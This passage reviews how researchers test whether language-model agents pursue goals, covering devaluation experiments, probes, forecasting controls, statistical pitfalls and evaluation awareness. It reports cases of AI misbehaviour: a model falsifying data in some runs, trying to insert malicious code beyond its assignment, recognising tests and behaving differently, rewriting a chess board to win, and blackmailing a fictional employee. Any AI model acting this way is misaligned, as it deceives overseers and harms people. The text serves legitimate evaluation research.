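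Scores differed from success rates. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, so it scored lower on the combined task. Models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below its ability.

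A low score does not mean that a model has no goals, since it may be pursuing a goal other than the one being tested. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A high score doesn't show goal-directedness in the biologists' sense either. An overtrained mouse that pressed as effectively as it could would score close to 1 while pressing produced the drink, and the score would not reveal that the mouse would keep pressing once the drink was worthless.

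In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They had it move through text mazes to a goal square. It chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

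One comparison resembles devaluation. The model collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of runs when there was no door and the key was useless. This large drop shows that fetching the key depended mostly on its usefulness. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes collected useless keys because keys usually lead to progress in the games described in its training text. Some of these pickups could also be accidental, because the model picked up the key just by stepping on its square. But when two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

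Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity. The best type of probe identified what was in each square of the maze with about 70% accuracy and could usually place the goal near its true position. A wrong turn may mean that the model isn't heading for the goal, or that it is mistaken about where things are. Probes can help distinguish these explanations better than watching behaviour alone. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze as the probe decoded it.

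Chance explains part of that agreement, because in an open maze two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal. Agreement was 88% in mazes with few walls and 37% in those with the most, where usually only one step is right. The probes also show only that the model's activity contains information about the maze. Changing that activity altered the model's steps only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so they have not yet shown that the model uses the map they decoded to choose its steps.

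Both studies give the model a goal in the prompt, so they measure how well it pursues that goal and cannot show whether it would form one of its own.

### Do models work for outcomes they prefer?

Researchers could instead ask a model to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or some number of another species. They can usually fit a consistent ranking to its choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such a ranking affects what a model does. Their seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

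Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged which text was better without knowing which outcome went with it. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

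| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A call for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since the range of uncertainty for the first result, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%. Larger gaps in the ranking did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays. The other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed. Zhou and Ackerman call this a utility-behaviour gap, meaning that a model can rank outcomes coherently without having any incentive to bring about the ones it prefers.

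This is good evidence against inferring goals directly from a model's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that the models have no goals. The prize existed only in the prompt, and the models had never experienced better writing leading to a better outcome, whereas the mice had earned hundreds of drinks by pressing. The results for harmful outcomes show that the models did not simply ignore the sponsor, but training to avoid harm could explain those results without any wish for a better outcome. The call for effort had by far the largest effect, which shows how readily these models respond to instructions.

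### A devaluation test for an agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for language model agents but reports no results from it. The experimenter would use rewards to train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy at length, to give certain responses. The experimenter would then make the outcome worthless, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent. Both copies would then choose again without feedback, for the same reason that the mice got no drink.

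The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the results might look. An agent can use an archive tool, which returns blue tokens, or a web tool, which returns green ones. During training, a blue token is worth two points and a green one is worth one, and the agent comes to choose the archive tool 90% of the time.

For the silent version, the evaluator removes both tools and lets the agent exchange tokens for points. Blue tokens now earn no points, and no message mentions the change. The tools have to be absent because if the agent used the archive tool and earned nothing, further training would make it use the tool less, whether or not blue tokens had ever mattered to it. Manusky and colleagues likewise fed their mice away from the lever.

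In the test, both tools are available again but return only the word "done". A mouse has to press many times in one test, so its pressing gradually dies out. An evaluator can restore an agent to the same saved state 100 times and record one choice each time.

| Training | What changed before the test | Archive tool chosen before | Archive tool chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | An unrelated yellow token lost its value, silently | 90% | 89% |
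| Brief | Blue tokens lost their value, silently | 90% | 35% |
| Long | Blue tokens lost their value, silently | 90% | 88% |
| Brief | Blue tokens lost their value, by announcement | 90% | 8% |
| Long | Blue tokens lost their value, by announcement | 90% | 12% |

With 100 choices, chance would move a figure near 35% by about nine percentage points either way, so the fall to 35% is too large to be explained by chance. The result with the yellow token shows that the exchange phase itself did not cause the fall. The briefly trained copy was therefore choosing the archive tool for the blue tokens or the points they brought. The copy with long training behaved like an overtrained mouse.

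That second result would mean little if the agent had not noticed the loss in value. Alcaraz and colleagues checked this by offering their rats both foods after the devaluation test, and the rats ate less of the one they had just filled up on. An evaluator could offer the agent a blue and a green token directly and see which it takes. This check is especially important for language models, because a reward in training changes the weights and need not appear in any text the agent reads. An agent that never sees its points may be unable to discover that blue tokens are now worthless.

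The response to the announcement is harder to interpret. In the example, the copy with long training ignored the silent change but almost stopped using the archive tool once it was told. It may have been pursuing tokens all along and needed a clear statement to override its habit. Or it may have read "blue tokens are now worthless" as a request not to collect them. Developers train models to follow implied requests, so an agent could comply even if the tokens were never its goal. The announcement still tests whether the agent knows which tool returns blue tokens, provided that nothing in the context states this.

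To help separate these explanations, the evaluator could tell another set of copies that blue tokens are worthless to a different agent with its own account. An agent that wants points for itself has no reason to react to this. If the copies avoid the archive tool anyway, they are responding to the wording.

Contingency degradation needs a similar adjustment. If blue tokens arrive whether or not the agent uses the archive tool, a mouse in its place would stop to save effort. A language model agent doesn't tire, so if calls carry no penalty, it loses nothing by continuing. It could then seem to act from habit when it only lacks a reason to stop. The omission version avoids this problem because each use of the tool would delay the next token.

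Schulz and Scheuber designed their experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. One is that people keep repeating an action because they poorly understand what it leads to. An agent with the same problem should ignore devaluation after both brief and long training, and do badly when asked which response earns which outcome. The other explanation is excessive habit. An agent with that problem should ignore devaluation only after long training, and should answer those questions correctly. Silencing the part of its network that links the cue to the response should then make it sensitive to devaluation again, as silencing the dorsolateral striatum did in mice. This last test is the most informative, but it may be impossible because an agent's habits and its knowledge of outcomes may not be in separate parts of the network.

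### What behaviour leaves open

A devaluation test in one setting does not establish what an agent will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such predictions have limits even if an observer knows the agent's goal and the agent always picks the action it expects to serve that goal best.

In one example, a medical AI system whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 works for 60 patients out of 100 and treatment 0 for 40. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 of the 100 training patients had naturally. Treatment 1 works for all 40 of those patients and treatment 0 for 20 of them. Nobody has seen how either treatment works at this blood pressure in patients like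 the other 60.

If the system believes that treatment 1 would fail for all 60 and treatment 0 would work for all of them, it would expect 40 recoveries with treatment 1 and 80 with treatment 0. If it believes the reverse, it would expect 100 with treatment 1 and 20 with treatment 0. Both beliefs fit everything it did in training, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The uncertainty comes only from the 60 unfamiliar patients. If 90 out of 100 had naturally had that blood pressure, the two sets of beliefs could differ only about the other ten. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that seeing an agent's behaviour in more environments can only narrow the range of possibilities. They also consider an agent that pursues something merely related to the goal that the observer measures. The observer can still partly predict its behaviour if they know how closely the two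 are related, but otherwise cannot predict it at all. These results are a strong argument against inferring goals from passive observation, and a reason to run devaluation tests in several settings, because each test records what the agent does in a new situation.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main reason is that goals can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger. Each added condition gives a different goal, and researchers have no general way to decide which description is correct. On this view, they are measuring how well their model fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse itself.

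Devaluation answers part of this objection. Manusky and colleagues filled mice up with chocolate on one day and vanilla on another. If a mouse presses less only after filling up on the flavour it had worked for, it was not pressing for just any drink. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) has a similar example, in which a rat may want a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or a big yellow cheese and a small pink one. An experimenter can tell these overlapping goals apart by putting the small cheeses in different places and watching where the rat goes. There will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested, such as the brand of chocolate, but an evaluator can choose the level of detail that matters for safety and report it.

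Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not predict from the weights which task a network had learned. This is a real difficulty, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. But the result concerns the raw weights of very simple networks, and Arghal and colleagues recovered useful information from a large model's activity while it worked. The disagreement is also smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests, since they accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

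### Devaluing a goal that nobody assigned

None of the studies described so far has devalued the outcome of an activity that an agent started without being given a task, so the following design is a proposal.

The evaluator first runs an agent without a task, with a neutral prompt and an easy way to do nothing, and looks for an activity that recurs under many wordings of the prompt. Suppose the agent keeps indexing files, as in the example at the start of this section. The evaluator then has to guess what the activity is for. The goal may be a complete index, quicker searches or an entry in the agent's own notes recording that it finished something.

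The evaluator then saves the agent's state halfway through the work and makes copies. In one group, a file listing shows that a complete index already exists. In a second group, the manual shows that the search tool no longer reads indexes. In a control group, the same amount of text describes a change to something unrelated. None of the texts mentions the agent's work or suggests that it should stop. The evaluator records whether each copy continues the index in its next action, before it can see any result.

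Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the control copies continue, as do 75% of those that learn about the search tool, but only 20% of those that find a complete index. This would suggest that the agent was working towards a complete index rather than quicker searches. If all three groups continued about 80% of the time, the half-finished list in the context might be prompting the agent to continue it. To test that, the evaluator could start further copies with an empty context, show them the same three texts and see whether they begin an index.

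In the contingency degradation test, new entries would appear automatically in the index at the same rate whether or not the agent worked on it. The agent needs a reason to stop, as with the tokens, so in a stricter version each entry it wrote would delay the next automatic one.

A clear drop in the behaviour after the evaluator devalues an outcome would be more informative than no change. If the agent carries on, it may have no goal, or the evaluator may have devalued the wrong outcome. Evaluators know what reward a trained agent received and can make it worthless, but they may not know what an agent is aiming for when its goal arose without a task. For example, when Cloos and colleagues' agents built towers on the island, they were unlikely to be aiming for a lasting tower, because the scaffold reset the island every hour. They may have been building to leave a record in their notes, or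 for the building itself. If an activity has no outcome beyond itself, the evaluator has nothing to devalue and cannot use this test to distinguish play from habit.

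## What else could explain a positive result?

A language model agent could look goal-directed when it isn't, for three reasons that hardly arise with a fly or a rat. Its training data probably includes descriptions of devaluation experiments, in which a mouse might stop pressing a lever for a drink it has tired of. The model may also detect that someone is testing it. Finally, its transcripts are in fluent English, so people easily read more into them than into lever presses.

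### Continuing a familiar story

Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the first problem with a 2025 study of anxiety. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire, and its score was in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When it read a story about a trauma, such as a military ambush, before answering, the score rose into the high range. A relaxation text then brought it partway down. GPT-4 may have been in a state that resembles anxiety, but it could also have produced the same scores just by continuing the story, because its training text describes how frightened people answer such questions. Schulz and Scheuber call the second possibility the extrapolation explanation.

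They set three criteria for anyone who claims that a machine shares a psychiatric process with people.

| Criterion | What the study has to show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The machine's history changed something in it | A comparison with an identical copy that lacks that history |
| Alternatives | Only a process shared with people explains the change | A separate test to exclude each other explanation |
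| Correspondence | The process fits one theory of the human case and not its rivals | An experiment on which the theories disagree |

Their example for correspondence is learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. They might have learned that nothing they did mattered, or passivity might be the default response to long shocks, which an animal suppresses once it finds it has control. For decades no behavioural experiment separated the two theories, because both predicted the same behaviour. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that were ending shocks by turning a wheel. Because these rats had control, they had no reason to learn that their actions didn't matter. But a day later they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control, which supports the default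 theory.

An agent can have goals without resembling a person, so an evaluator doesn't need all of this. The cause criterion applies unchanged. In place of the other two, the evaluator must rule out other explanations of the behaviour, such as habit, following instructions or continuing a familiar text.

Schulz and Scheuber propose testing for extrapolation by having at least two language models, from developers other than the subject's, forecast the result. Each model sees the text that the subject will see and a description of what the researcher will measure. It then predicts the result for a person who has read the text and for a model that has read it, under several wordings. The researcher decides in advance how close a prediction must be to count as a match.

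Schulz and Scheuber asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to predict the results of the anxiety study. All three answered that they did not know the study, yet they predicted the rise and fall in GPT-4's anxiety scores, including the approximate size of each. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or only continuing the text, because it would give the same answers either way.

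A failed forecast also leaves other explanations open. In new runs of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell more after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted, and the difference persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. This doesn't prove that the model relaxed. The forecasting models may have been poor at the task, or Claude Sonnet 4.5's training may have made it unusually sensitive to some wording. Schulz and Scheuber treat such a result as a reason to look for the cause inside the tested model.

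This check would suit agents without a task. If forecasting models were given the prompt from the island study and predicted that 75% of agents would build a tower, and about 75% did, the towers would be no evidence of anything beyond what the prompt and ordinary human writing suggest. The models would be less likely to predict that agents would throw the rock to produce more cubes, but even a missed forecast would not explain why the agents did so.

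When the history is in the weights and not in the context, there is no text to show a forecasting model. In this case, Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing a "told copy", the model from before training with the training history described in its context. In a devaluation test, for example, the copy would read that it had earned blue tokens with the archive tool and that the tokens had since become worthless. If it avoided the tool as much as the trained agent did, a description alone can produce the same result. If it didn't avoid the tool, the training probably added something, provided that the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

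Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them. Eleven fully met the cause criterion. Another 25 met it in part, often because they compared the machine with an identical copy but recorded only a questionnaire score. No study of a machine trained on text excluded extrapolation with a forecast or a told copy. Nine studies had no extrapolation to exclude, because the machine had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. Thirteen studies reported data that supported an alternative explanation. Three compared rival theories of the human process, none conclusively.

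Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the studies for this audit. They classified 41 of the 43 studies the same way but agreed less often about the alternatives criterion, and no person checked their work. The finding about missing forecasts is the most reliable, since it takes little judgement to see whether a study ran a forecast.

### Recognising a test

An agent that recognises a test may do what it expects the testers to want, or do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At the second-highest reasoning setting mentioned, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved; in one task, for example, it falsified data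 in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing.

More realistic tasks prompt fewer such remarks. OpenAI had models continue 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra's actions received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, they received about 57% fewer. Stated recognition of a test therefore doesn't explain the difference.

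A positive result could still arise because a model recognised the test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats what models write as a lower bound on recognition, since models that don't reason before answering mention a test less than 1% of the time. Anthropic has also looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the results, 6.5% of the model's turns showed such signs without mention of a test, while the model mentioned a test in about 1.1%. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore leave most of the suspected cases in the data.

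Signals inside a model can also be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, every probe would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But test prompts may differ from ordinary ones in topic or format, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model never used it.

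A model may also recognise that it is being tested without changing what it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in tests as it did with real users.

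The question is still open for GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the details. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the setting is simulated, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. But the institute notes that models from other companies have done harm in a real environment after wrongly stating that parts of it were simulated.

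The best way to check whether an agent behaves as it does because it recognises a test is to vary the cue at random. If an agent without a task indexes its files, the evaluator could add a line to a random half of the runs stating that they are part of a test. If the agent indexed files in 80% of runs with the line and 40% without it, recognition would explain much of the behaviour. Equal rates would not rule out recognition, since the agent may already have suspected a test in both groups. Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is less reliable, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to mention one.

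Using many different situations also helps. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of variants of only three extreme scenarios, and the model showed clear signs of recognising all three (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Reading too much into transcripts

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe, who began learning sign language in the 1960s, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as an invented name, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance.

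Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. The trainers had repeated the mistake made with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing.

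Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming, namely reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories and exaggerated descriptions. People often retell how GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit, but seldom add that a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's main claim about OpenAI's o3, because the model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

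As a control, they also suggest keeping the structure of an experiment but making its story harmless. If a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down, but wavers as much when told to recommend one dessert after learning that another is better, conflicting information is enough to explain the behaviour without a fear of death. Likewise, if an agent copies its files after reading that its server will close, an evaluator could test whether it also copies unrelated files when their server is due to close.

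Several researchers defended the field in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, lead author of an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said that a deliberately shocking demonstration can teach people about the risks. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that the team had prominently described the study as a stress test. Ryan Greenblatt objected to being grouped with weaker work, because Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control condition in his study. Sören Mindermann wanted machine learning researchers to have more training in experimental design, but argued that quick, less rigorous exploration is still necessary while models change so fast.

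Harry Mayne supports the critique in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* by separating two uses of such studies. One striking case can show that a behaviour is possible, but to decide how much effort to spend on preventing it, people also need to know how often it occurs in realistic conditions. This distinction resolves much of the dispute, because Lynch's demonstration can show that a behaviour is possible without measuring its frequency, while a claim that an agent tends to form its own goals needs that measurement.

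The two sides also disagree about using words such as "wants" and "pretends". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about the actor's own wishes. The comparison is fair, but less reassuring if the model plays the same character for nearly every user, because that character's usual behaviour then matters for safety, whatever causes it.

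Researchers often have another language model score the transcripts, as Cloos and colleagues did in their island study. This saves time, but the transcripts can still be misinterpreted. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical outputs with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that the scores are right either. One benchmark of deception had a reported agreement of 97.1%, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was true.

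A judge that mistakes one aimless run in ten for goal-directed behaviour will find about ten goals in 100 aimless runs. An evaluator can measure this error by mixing in records from a program that picks its commands at random. All the records should contain only actions, because a sentence such as "I want to finish the index" would reveal which ones came from a language model and could sway the judge. Some of the records should also be scored by people who don't know which source each came from.

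### A hundred runs of one model

Suppose that 80 out of 100 runs of one model begin with a project. The true rate for that model, with that prompt and those settings, is probably within eight percentage points of 80%. But the result is little evidence about language models in general, because the evaluator has tested one subject a hundred times, as if Maye and colleagues had tested only one fly.

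The evaluator now adds 100 runs of each of four more models. The five models start projects in 80%, 20%, 60%, 10% and 50% of their runs, an average of 44%. The standard error of this average would be about 2 points if all 500 runs were independent, but it is about 13 points when calculated from the differences between the five models. As with prompt wordings, more runs of each model would barely reduce it.

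Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per model, and ρ measures how much more alike two runs of the same model are than runs of different models. In the example, ρ is about 0.31, so the design effect is about 32. The 500 runs therefore give about as much information as 16 independent runs.

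The same problem arises when researchers repeat prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and found that they were statistically equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. The published margins of error were less than half as wide as they should have been. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this mistake is hard to notice because the estimate itself doesn't change.

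Adding models helps, but standard methods can still overstate certainty when the set is small. *GYROval* reports a false alarm rate of 8% to 12%, instead of the intended 5%, for comparisons of 11 to 20 models. The models are also not fully independent of each other, according to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024). Many have learned from much of the same text, so a tendency they share may have a single origin. But for a developer deciding whether to release one model, the relevant evidence is a hundred runs of that model, provided they cover enough prompts.

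### What a machine makes easier

Evaluators can copy a model exactly, which gives them better controls than any biologist has. Schulz and Scheuber describe an earlier experiment by Schulz that used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If control over rewards made no difference, this would happen about once in 65,000 experiments. However, Schulz tested only one model and did not run a told copy.

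A complete record of the input also lets an evaluator replay an agent's history with a single event changed, which nobody can do with a mouse. However, some providers hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, and hardly anyone outside a company can check whether a model's training text included a description of a particular experiment.

Researchers can also measure and alter a model's internal activity without changing its input. If two copies read the same text but behave differently after researchers alter the activity of one, the text can't explain the difference. The change may still have strengthened a character that the model learned from human writing. To check, an evaluator can tell an unaltered copy to play that character and see whether it behaves like the altered one.
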